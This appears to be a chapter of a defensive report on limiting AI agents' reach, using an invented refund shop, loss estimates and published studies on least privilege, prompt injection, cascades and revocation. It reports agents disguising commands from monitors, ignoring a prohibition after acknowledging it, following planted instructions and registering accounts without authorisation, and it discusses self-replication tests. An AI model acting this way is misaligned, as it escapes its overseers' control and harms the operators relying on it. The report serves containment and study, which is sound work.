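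*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of vulnerabilities and containment, recommends preserving both network records and transcripts during a run, so that staff can quickly spot an agent exceeding its scope. The behavior of OpenAI's agents is one reason to keep the two separately. METR found that an agent had disguised a command it ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. An assessor can avoid relying on either statement by recording network traffic on a machine the agent can't reach and comparing that record with the transcript.

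In the invented shop, the assessor could leave a dummy deployment token on the refund assistant's machine, use it on a Friday evening, and see who responds. If nobody has responded by Monday morning, the ten-hour delay assumed in the estimate of wrong refunds is too short. At 30 refunds an hour, a 60-hour delay would raise the estimated loss from $60,000 to $360,000.

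## Reducing reach and measuring what it costs

Once an assessor has checked a system's actual boundary, the operator can start removing access. Most measures for doing this are older than language models. Operators usually know the measures, but not how much loss each prevents or how much useful work it stops.

### Which term each measure changes

In the expected-loss formula, reducing access mostly lowers *q*, the chance that a task ends in a particular harmful action once it has gone wrong, and *L*, the loss from that action. It usually doesn't change *p*, the chance that a task goes wrong, although preventing an agent from opening strangers' web pages can lower *p* too, because the agent will read fewer planted instructions.

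Limiting a credential to the current task lowers *L*, because a mistake can affect less. Making it expire soon lowers *q*, because a copy the agent finds later no longer works. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that does both. When the model requests a tool call, a separate policy program decides whether to allow it and, if so, issues a signed token. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

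Separating read from write access lets an agent read widely without being able to change much, which lowers *q* for destructive actions. Jarmak describes an agent diagnosing a failed software release. It can read the configuration, logs and health checks at any time, but to undo the release it must submit a request naming the service and the version to restore. If a person or policy program approves, the agent gets a token that expires after that operation. Read-only access does much less to prevent disclosure, since anything an agent can read may end up in its output.

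Restricting network routes lowers *q* for any action that needs the blocked connection. Caps on spending and rate lower *L* by limiting what a repeated action can do before someone responds. Delaying deletions lowers *q* for permanent loss because people have time to cancel, but the delay has to cover every way of deleting, and Railway's at first did not.

Keeping backups under a separate authority lowers *L*, because the organisation can recover more of what it loses. Jarmak's rule is that the agent should have no credential that lets it delete or rewrite backups or shorten how long they are kept. The rule also covers indirect routes, such as editing a permission rule or asking a helper service that has the necessary rights. An assessor can check this by calculating the agent's effective reach and confirming that it excludes the backups. The agent can still have read access to the date of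 the last successful backup.

Jarmak recommends testing both what such boundaries block and what they allow. A forbidden write should fail under the agent's ordinary identity. Under the approved identity, the intended operation should succeed, but neighbouring destructive ones should fail. The operator should repeat the tests whenever a role or tool changes.

### Why a prompt instruction removes nothing from reach

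Telling an agent never to delete the database doesn't remove its credentials, so its reach stays the same. The instruction can still lower *p* or *q*, but how much depends heavily on the model. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes attacks that planted email-forwarding rules in an agent's memory. Without a defence, they succeeded every time against both GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Adding a prompt instruction not to act on such rules reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.1 to 0 of 50, but all 50 attacks on GPT-4.1-mini still succeeded. An operator who tested the instruction on GPT-5.1 and later switched to the cheaper model would have lost the protection, even with the same prompt.

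A model may also acknowledge an instruction and later act against it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and was then told not to go ahead with installing a particular tool. It acknowledged the message but installed the tool after reading routine forwarded content. The paper concludes that prohibitions need to be enforced in software.

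Agents also can't be relied on to choose the least powerful tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could handle. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), six of the eleven chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. They did so more often after the less powerful tool had failed. An instruction to follow least privilege helped only a little once failures built up, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Labelling each tool with its privilege level makes the instruction more effective, but removing tools the agent doesn't need is more reliable than either.

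### The refund assistant, one measure at a time

All the figures in this example are invented. The refund assistant handles 100,000 tickets a year and resolves 90% of them without a human. When it uses the weaker model and can reach the backups, the expected cost of database deletion is $1,000,000 a year. Suppose also that the assistant discloses all 10,000 customer records once every two years on average, costing $50,000 each time, and makes a faulty run of refunds equally often, costing $60,000 each time. These add $25,000 and $30,000 a year, bringing the total expected cost to $1,055,000 a year.

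Each row below applies one measure to the original system:

| Measure | Term it changes | Reach afterwards | Expected yearly loss | Tickets resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10,000 records, the database and its backups, unlimited refunds of up to $200 | $1,055,000 | 90% |
| Record key that opens only the ticket's customer and expires with the ticket | *L* of disclosure | One record per ticket | $1,030,000 | 87% |
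| Read-only access to the machine's files | None | Unchanged, except that the assistant can't alter the files | $1,055,000 | 89% |
| No internet access from the machine | *q* of disclosure | Data can still leave by email | $1,045,000 | 85% |
| At most 10 refunds an hour | *L* of wrong refunds | $2,000 an hour | $1,035,000 | 89% |
| 48-hour delay on deletions, with staff cancelling nine wrong ones in ten | *q* of permanent deletion | Unchanged, but staff can cancel | $155,000 | 90% |
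| Backups under a separate authority | *L* of deletion | The database without its backups | $59,000 | 90% |

Read-only file access saves nothing because the assistant needs only to read the deployment token in order to use it.

The new record key, the internet block and the refund cap together save $45,000 a year. Separating the backups saves $996,000, about 22 times as much, and the assistant can still handle all the same tickets because it never needed the backups. Adding the deletion delay to the three smaller measures would raise their combined saving to $945,000. The four together would save more than separation only if staff cancelled more than about 95% of wrong deletions in time.

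Revoking the forgotten token would save the full $1,000,000, slightly more than separating the backups, but somebody would have to find the token first. Separating the backups also protects the shop against other credentials that nobody has found. The savings overlap, so once the backups are separate, revoking the token saves only another $4,000 a year, but it is still worth doing because it costs nothing.

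The smaller measures matter more once the largest loss is gone. Suppose each ticket that the assistant no longer resolves takes $4 of a person's time. The new record key then costs $12,000 a year and saves $25,000, and the refund cap costs $4,000 and saves $20,000. Blocking internet access costs $20,000 and saves $10,000, but it saves almost nothing if the new key is already in place. With separate backups, the new key and the cap, the expected loss is about $14,000 a year and the assistant resolves 86% of tickets.

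This calculation covers only three kinds of harm. An open internet connection could also let the assistant act against outside organisations, as agents did in the summer's evaluations. A shop that took this risk seriously might reasonably choose to block the connection even though it would affect some tickets. The shop could instead block only the connection to the deployment system, which would close the path to the database without affecting any tickets.

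### Limiting what a sub-agent inherits

An agent that can hand work to other agents needs a limit on what it can pass on. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sub-agent cannot do more damage than its parent could.

Each agent in the model has a scope, which includes the resources it may use. Each resource has a damage rating from 0 to 1. The agent also has a damage budget, with a ceiling and a running total of what it has already used. It can reach a resource if the resource is in its scope and

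rating ≤ ceiling − amount used

A sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the permissions of its own role, so it contains nothing that the parent's scope lacks. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and its running total starts from the parent's, so it has no more budget left than the parent does. The sub-agent therefore can't reach any resource that its parent couldn't. The same proof applies each time an agent delegates further.

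Suppose a parent agent has a ceiling of 0.5, has used 0.2, and tries to issue a refund rated 0.4. It has only 0.3 left, so the system refuses. A sub-agent that inherits the 0.2 already used also has at most 0.3 left. If the sub-agent's total started from zero, it would have 0.5 and could issue the refund on the parent's behalf.

The theorem therefore assumes that the system narrows the scope at every step, carries the used budget forward, and applies the same damage ratings to every agent. Software outside the model must do all of this, and every call must pass through it. Muruaga tested 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and all of them behaved as expected. These tests check the implementation, but they don't show that a real organisation's damage ratings are right.

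The limit applies to each chain of agents separately, so it doesn't cap the combined total of several sub-agents working at once. For example, if an assistant with $1,000 of refund budget left starts five sub-agents with $1,000 each, none exceeds its parent's budget, but together they could pay out $5,000. The shop can prevent this by making them all draw on one shared budget. A sub-agent can also return text that contains planted instructions. The parent may follow them, and the damage could then extend to everything the parent is allowed to do.

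### Measured results

Most of the best published measurements of least privilege come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. In the attacked versions of these tasks, some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions.

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026), who works for the identity-security company Silverfort, tested permissions tailored to each request. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes down which tools the task needs, some of the allowed inputs and any necessary order. Ordinary code then checks every call against this plan.

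Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used policies written in advance for each area of work. They also checked where sensitive inputs came from, so that a payment could go to a recipient the user had named but not to one that appeared only in an untrusted document. Muruaga's system prohibits certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company.

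| System | Model | Successful attacks | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, strict | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 2.0% | Blocked a call in 31.1% of tasks |
| Shavit, lighter | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 4.3% | Blocked a call in 8.8% of tasks |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer tasks completed |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer tasks completed |
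| Muruaga, refusing risky actions | Claude models | Data theft: 75–100% → 0% | 13.9 points fewer tasks completed |
| Muruaga, with simulated human approval | Claude models | Not measured separately | 8.6 points fewer tasks completed |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different methods. Shavit replayed logs of earlier runs, so the agent couldn't try another way to finish a blocked task or carry out an attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured completion on tasks without attacks, while Muruaga measured it with planted instructions present. For the data-theft figures, Muruaga inserted the malicious call directly, to test the limits as if an attacker fully controlled the model.

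Shavit's results support giving agents wide read access and narrow write access. The lighter version doesn't check calls that only read the user's own data, and it drops the rules about order. Leaving those reads unchecked didn't increase the number of attacks that reached a harmful step, and it nearly halved the share of tasks with a blocked call, from 16.2% to 8.8%. But when Shavit also exempted web page fetches in the strict version, successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out.

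How much these systems help depends on how often the model would follow planted instructions without them. In a live pilot, Shavit found that GPT-5.2 followed them in none of 20 undefended runs, so the checks had nothing to prevent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a rate of 33.2% for the newer GPT-5.4, and the difference is far too large to be chance. They tested the model with reasoning turned off, which may account for some of the difference. An operator needs to measure the undefended rate in its own configuration before crediting a defense with any reduction.

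The quality of the policies matters as much as the software that enforces them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their system with an earlier one, Progent, using policies that the model generated itself. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks and their system completed 78%. When Muruaga gave Progent hand-written policies, it completed slightly more tasks than Muruaga's own system. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote their policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions. A real operator can't see future tasks in advance, so its policies will probably block more legitimate work than theirs did.

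Limiting which actions an agent may take also fails to prevent harm from a permitted action with the wrong details. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but left 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks possible. Removing one prohibited combination from its list allowed 39.9% of the data thefts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The benchmark recorded no executed attacks on its banking tasks, but some planted payments still went to the user's existing payees. A dishonest customer of the invented shop would also be an existing payee, so the shop would still need its refund cap.

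Some measures cause little or no loss of useful work. In Goel's small experiment, taking secrets out of the environment variables cut unsafe runs from ten in ten to none, and the agent still completed every task. Checking pipeline scripts against a policy did equally well in a separate scenario. Restricting the agent to a list of allowed tools cut unsafe runs from four in ten to none and completed tasks from seven to six, but ten runs are too few to establish either effect.

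### How tight limits backfire

Permissions that are too narrow can leave an agent without the data or tools it needs. Jarmak describes a company whose agents made decisions from partial data because they could see too little of its systems. Shavit found that at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed permissions may omit access that a task needs while granting access to unrelated sensitive data.

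A refused call may also lead an agent to try a more powerful tool. The failures in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* were temporary errors, not refusals, but an agent may well react to both the same way. An operator who restricts a narrow tool while leaving a shell available could therefore make the agent more likely to use the shell.

Staff have a similar incentive. If the refund assistant can't open an order placed under a second email address, a support worker may paste the customer's details into the ticket or lend the assistant their own login. The inventory would then understate what the assistant can reach. People rarely report such workarounds, so they are hard to count, but an operator can look for employee logins active at unlikely hours. A quick, official way to request more access gives staff less reason to work around the limits.

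Approval requests are a common compromise, but they work only if somebody reads them. One vendor reports that users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests. Muruaga's 8.6-point figure depends on a person being available to approve the action, and it doesn't measure whether that person would recognise an attack. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending the rest to a person.

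Suppose the refund assistant issues 40,000 refunds a year, 5% of them above $150. If the finance manager had to approve every refund, there would be about 110 requests a day, nearly all of them correct. Requiring approval only above $150 would reduce that to five or six a day, few enough to check each one against the order. A faulty run could then pay out at most $150 at a time without approval, so at the original speed and response time it would cost $45,000 instead of $60,000.

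## Tracking coupling across many systems

Other companies' agents can harm an operator even if it limits its own agent well. Agents built on the same model may all make the same error on the same day, and one system's failure can cause another's. A reach graph of a single system shows neither risk, so somebody has to measure coupling across many systems.

### One model behind many agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers, which run their own models. A price change, an outage or a safety regression at one company could therefore affect many products at once. For example, if an update made a model more likely to follow planted instructions, every agent that used the new version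 would become easier to attack.

Suppose 1,000 shops use agents built on one model, and each has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year (all invented numbers). On average ten shops a year lose their data, whether or not the losses are related. How much the number varies from year to year depends on the correlation *ρ* between any two shops. With *n* shops and a chance *p* for each:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

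With no correlation, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about 3, and a year with more than 20 losses would be very rare. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 32. In the extreme case, every loss comes from one flaw in the shared model, so all 1,000 shops lose their databases in one year out of 100 and none do in the other 99.

A failure might cost a shop more when many other shops fail at the same time, because recovery often depends on outside help. Otherwise, failing together wouldn't change any one shop's expected loss. More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover that one customer's data. A hosting company with 1,000 such requests in one morning would probably take much longer. An assessor who assumes that a shop can recover 95% of a loss should ask whether that would still be true if the hosting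 company's other customers needed help too.

Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers, which helps if switching is quick and the second model doesn't have the same fault. Staufer and colleagues point out that concentration may also make evaluation easier, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

### A chain of bank withdrawals

Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Automated withdrawals from banks could work this way. Suppose a bank has a million accounts of $10,000 each, or $10 billion in deposits, and keeps $2 billion in cash. Agents manage 300,000 of the accounts and have permission to move the money. (These numbers are also invented.)

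1. A false report that the bank is failing appears online. The agents run on the same model and read the same news, so most of them request a transfer to another bank.
2. The payment system executes 10,000 transfers a minute, worth $100 million. The bank runs out of cash in 20 minutes.
3. The bank sells bonds in a hurry to raise more cash, which pushes down their price.
4. Other banks own the same bonds. Agents that manage accounts there read about the fall in price and start withdrawing as well.

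People could break this chain. The bank could publicly refute the report, or the central bank could lend it cash, but neither is likely to happen within 20 minutes. If the bank limits transfers by agents to $1,000 per account per day, the agents can withdraw at most $300 million a day, so the cash lasts more than six days. The agents are still as likely to make the same mistake together, but people have time to respond.

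How far a chain like this runs depends on *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *R* is below 1, a chain has 1 / (1 − *R*) failures on average, including the first. That is two failures if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the chain may continue until no banks are left to fail. Extra time to respond lowers *R* because people can stop some failures from spreading. Lowering *R* prevents the most damage when *R* is close to 1.

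Cascades of this kind among AI agents remain mostly theoretical. The attack on Hugging Face resembled one in that about 700 agents joined it through a shared service, but they all belonged to one company's evaluation. For banks, the evidence is simulations and warnings. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is running scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on "herding", in which many agents make similar trades at once. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputes.

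Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* adds that she thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action. If she is right, much of the protection will have to come from limits on speed and amount.

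Stix and colleagues recommend using threat modelling and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) to assess whether failures could cascade across connected systems, including ones that don't use AI. The invented shop could start by asking its payment company what would happen if the refund assistants at all the businesses it serves issued refunds at full speed on the same afternoon.

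### What the count of 177,436 tools found

Regulators can't monitor these risks without knowing what agents connect to. The broadest published measurement is Stein's March 2026 study of MCP tools, which was part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. Stein searched GitHub, a registry called Smithery and two public lists, and found 73,338 possible MCP servers. After removing duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a real server. This left 19,388 verified servers offering 177,436 tools.

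The same model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action tools, and people checked samples of its work. As a proxy for use, Stein counted monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install software packages.

| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
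| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

AISI's online summary gives slightly different values for some of these, including 24% for the starting share of action tools.

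Tools that control a browser or a whole computer account for much of the rise in action tools. About 94% of downloads of general-purpose tools were for ones that let an agent act. Among downloads of perception tools, about 95% were for ones that gave access only to a constrained environment, such as one database. Agents are therefore gaining the ability to change things mostly in places where an inventory can't list every possible action.

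The shift seems to come more from what people installed than from what developers published. Action tools were only 36% of published tools, and the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%.

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support work that Stein rates as medium-stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. Many of the payment tools move cryptocurrency directly, and these transfers may be irreversible. The count of 1,578 servers may include some that only display invoices or payment histories, because the study describes it both as the number of servers that can execute payments and as the number with any payment tools.

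Outside finance, high-stakes tools are still rare in public collections. They include tools for filing taxes, managing medication and navigating drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually support a less critical part of the job. Medical tools, for example, can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

### How far to trust the download figures

Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download data, so the rise from 27% to 65% covers just the 24% of tools that those servers offer. The study misses companies' private connectors entirely, and its download data leave out servers that a provider hosts remotely. These gaps probably matter most for high-stakes uses, since a bank is unlikely to publish the connector to its payment system.

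Download counts also don't measure how often a server is used. A test system that installs a server on every new virtual machine may generate thousands of downloads without doing any real work, while a company might install the server once and call it a million times. Stein had to assume, too, that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If 15 of a browser server's 20 tools click, type or otherwise act, each download counts as 75% action, even if the agent only reads pages.

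The early figures date from when the protocol was very new and replacing custom connectors. Some of the 36-fold growth in published tools therefore reflects people switching to the new standard, which did not increase what their agents could reach.

Classification errors are a smaller problem for action tools than they might seem, because human validators agreed well with those labels (a kappa of 0.7) and random errors would make a real trend look weaker. For example, if the model mislabelled 10% of tools in each direction, a true rise from 20% to 70% would appear as a rise from 26% to 66%.

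The trend in general-purpose tools is much less certain, because agreement on generality was only fair (a kappa of 0.3) and a few servers, each with a single label, account for most downloads. Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of NPM downloads, and the top thirteen on PyPI accounted for 43% of downloads there. If one server made up 10% of all downloads in the final month, changing its label would move the general-purpose share by ten points, more than the whole reported rise from 41% to 50%.

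Anyone who needs the geographic figures should check them against the latest version of the paper. The paper's text and AISI's summary both attribute 5% of downloads to China, but one of the paper's tables gives 11%. The 5% covers only servers with action tools, and the 11% covers all tools. If action tools make up about 65% of all downloads, China would need to account for roughly a fifth of the remaining downloads for both figures to be right. This is possible but would be surprising. The paper also puts the US share at about half in one place and 57% in another. All these shares come from PyPI, whose users are disproportionately Western.

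The direction of the main result is still believable, because the rise in action tools is large, it appears among registered companies as well as in the whole sample, and the spread of browser automation explains it. The exact size of the rise is much less certain.

Counting public tools also helps researchers notice new kinds of connection early. A tool that gives agents a wallet at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before the company announced agent wallets on its website. This advantage may not last if agents can write their own tool for each task, since there would be no reason to publish those tools.

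### Approval and reversibility in practice

Model developers can count the tool calls that agents actually make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on the company's models. Claude rated each call in context. According to its ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

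The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper limit. Anthropic checked the ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. At least 270,000 calls in the sample therefore had no visible human involvement, although some customers may review the results later. Involvement was also lower for the most complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest.

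The 0.8% figure can understate how many tasks include an irreversible call, because it is a share of calls and a task may need many. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks have none and some have several. The percentage also counts all irreversible calls equally, whether they send a reminder email or a wire transfer.

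Anthropic can see more of how people use Claude Code, because it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This is reasonable for code that somebody will test before release, but it offers little protection against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

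Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so capability alone probably doesn't explain it. People seem to have given the agent more freedom as they came to trust it. However, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

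Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, compared with 90% of the downloads in Stein's. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that downloads overstate how much of agents' work is programming. The high share of action tools is compatible with the low share of irreversible calls, because editing a file counts as an action but can usually be undone. Anthropic's data covers only one company's models and can't always be used to distinguish a real trade from a simulated one.

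### What developers disclose

Neither study shows whether an operator could stop a particular agent. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents and found ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms a customer could not stop one agent without stopping them all. Twelve agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank.

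When an entry is blank, a customer can't check before buying whether the agent has that safeguard. The safeguard may still exist, since the researchers didn't test the agents and only four developers gave substantive comments.

The Index can't yet show a trend, because the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used broader criteria and covered 67 systems in less depth. Both editions report that developers publish much more about what their agents can do than about how they manage the risks.

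### What a better series would record

If the invented shop raised its refund cap to $2,000, Stein's figures wouldn't change, because the tool would be the same and there would be no new downloads. The share of irreversible calls probably wouldn't change either.

A better series would record four things: how many calls agents make, what authority each call uses, how much value it moves, and how much of that value somebody could recover. Authority means the permission behind the call and whether a person approved it. The table shows why the number of calls isn't enough, using invented figures for a payment company's business with agents:

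| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Share that move money | 40% | 40% |
| Of those, share without human approval | 50% | 75% |
| Average value moved | $50 | $400 |
| Recoverable fraction | 90% | 50% |
| Unrecoverable value moved without approval | $100,000 | $5,400,000 |

The number of calls falls by a tenth and the share that move money stays the same, but the amount in the last row is 54 times as large. That amount measures exposure rather than loss, since most of the payments are presumably correct.

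Monthly totals would still not reveal the chain of bank withdrawals, which could be over in 20 minutes. Detecting it would also require data on the busiest minute of each month and the model behind each call. For payments, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents' transactions are in particular markets or periods, and how closely they are correlated.

Banks and payment companies are best placed to collect this, because they process the transactions and know their value. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff blog, suggests requiring people to register wallets that agents control, capping the value or volume those wallets can move, and flagging unusual transactions. Registration would make the count possible, and a cap would slow a chain of withdrawals. The Bank of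 England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says the Bank's Financial Policy Committee intends to expand its monitoring of AI-related risks.

Outside registered wallets, a bank can count agents' transactions only if it can recognise an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Six others present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so a bank would probably record their transfers as the customer's own.

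## Deciding whether a change crosses a threshold

Counts of tools and transactions show coupling growing across thousands of systems, but an operator has to decide about one change at a time. Most changes give a system more of what it already had, so the assessor can put a larger number into the existing estimate. A threshold change makes a new kind of harm reachable or removes the last means of stopping a harm. The existing estimate then either has no row for the harm or relies on a recovery or response that is no longer possible, so the operator needs a new inventory, a new reach graph and new tests of the model. A higher score from a better harness doesn't require these, because the model can't reach anything new.

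### Five tests

The tests below are a synthesis, and no single source proposes them as a set. A change crosses a threshold if any of these happens:

1. Reading becomes changing.
2. A bounded environment becomes an open one.
3. Reversible effects become irreversible.
4. The operator can no longer revoke the system's access, because the system can create credentials, copies of itself or funds.
5. Action at human pace becomes action by many copies at once.

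The closest published list is by Stein, who names five attributes of tools that widen what agents can do. Three resemble tests listed here: the moves from perception to action, from constrained to unconstrained environments, and from small-scale to widespread use. The other two are higher stakes and tools written by AI. Stein adds that a large action space is not itself a harm. Similarly, crossing a threshold is a reason to reassess the system, not a harm in itself, and sometimes the operator will reasonably go ahead.

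A system that can only read can disclose information or give someone a wrong answer. Once it can write, it can also destroy or falsify records that other people and programs rely on, without anyone having to believe its output first. Stein makes the same distinction about a misaligned agent limited to reasoning tools, which could deceive its users but not act by itself. Read access can still be more dangerous than write access. An assistant that can read one file containing an administrator's password might expose a whole company, whereas permission to save drafts in a folder nobody else uses adds no new way to do harm.

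Openness matters because an assessor can't list every harmful action that is possible on the live internet, and the victims may have no connection with the operator. Someone assessing OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation beforehand would have had little reason to list Hugging Face as a possible victim. But a general-purpose tool doesn't always create an open environment. A model might be able to run any program, but only on a machine that has no network connection or credentials and that the operator wipes after every task. Those programs can affect almost nothing as long as the isolation holds.

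An operator can let a system act and correct its mistakes later only if the effects can be undone. Even a perfect alarm can't prevent the irreversible action that triggers it. Stein attributes past incidents, in which agents deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, to tools for irreversible actions. A test based on reversibility also needs a minimum loss, because even a reminder email can't be unsent. A sensible minimum is the largest loss the operator could absorb.

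When a system repeats a harmful action, the loss keeps growing unless someone revokes its access. Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios along two axes, severity and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt). They use "deviation" for a harmful event that is relatively easy to contain. A system that can renew its own access can cause more persistent harm, even if it does no more damage per hour than before. A coding agent that creates temporary passwords for test databases is an exception if those passwords stop working when its own login does, because the operator can still stop everything at once.

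Finally, going from one assistant to a thousand copies can cross a threshold, because the copies can all make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas somebody may notice a single assistant's first mistake before it makes its tenth. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a sudden jump in how widely a system is distributed also suddenly increases its contextual and reachable capabilities. They recommend releasing systems in stages, with an audit before each stage. But a thousand copies that each summarise a document for a different employee don't cross this threshold if an employee still has to read each summary and act before it has any effect.

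### Measuring whether access can still be revoked

The assessor can answer most of the revocation question from the reach graph. They list every credential and identity the system could have obtained or created by the time of an emergency, then remove everything the operator would revoke and anything that would stop working as a result. The resources the system could still read or change with what remains are its residual reach. If these include nothing important, the operator can stop the system.

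This calculation gives an upper limit, and tests are needed to find out whether a model could actually keep its access. The closest published tests measure self-replication, in which a model copies itself to computers that its operator doesn't control. AISI's RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, divides this into obtaining resources such as money and computers, extracting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying the model to another machine, and keeping it running there. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

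AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings and cautions that success there doesn't show that a model could copy itself under real conditions. Real replication is difficult partly because every stage has to work. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). If it could try each stage three times, it would succeed at each about 94% of the time and complete all four in about 77% of attempts. So it matters a great deal whether a failed attempt alerts someone who could prevent another try.

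AISI's live-internet runs of July 2026 provide later evidence about one of the stages. OpenAI reports that during those runs GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers without authorisation. The model didn't copy itself, and AISI wasn't testing whether it could. But the operator can't by itself revoke the model's access to such accounts, and may not know they exist.

A company that uses a hosted model needs a simpler test than RepliBench. The invented shop doesn't have the model's weights, so the refund assistant can't steal them there. To run another copy, the assistant would need only an account with the model's developer and money to pay for it. The assessor can run the assistant in a copy of the shop's systems and tell it to keep working for as long as possible. After an hour, the assessor revokes everything in *D* and checks whether the assistant can still act. If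 it can't in any of 30 runs, the true rate at which it can could still be as high as about 10%.

### Five changes to the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has revoked the forgotten token, put the backups under a separate authority, and given the assistant a key that opens one customer's record at a time. The assistant can issue at most ten refunds an hour, each of up to $200. If a faulty run continues for ten hours, it costs at most 100 × $200 = $20,000. The payment account holds $500,000, and the shop could absorb a loss of $100,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

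The shop is now considering five changes. The tests compare the system before and after each change. The assistant can already send email, issue refunds and use the internet.

| | Reading becomes changing | Bounded becomes open | Reversible becomes irreversible | Access can't be revoked | Many copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Test again | Test again | Test again | Test again | No |
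| Calendar connector | For the calendar only | No | No | No | No |
| Uncapped refunds | No | No | Yes | No | No |
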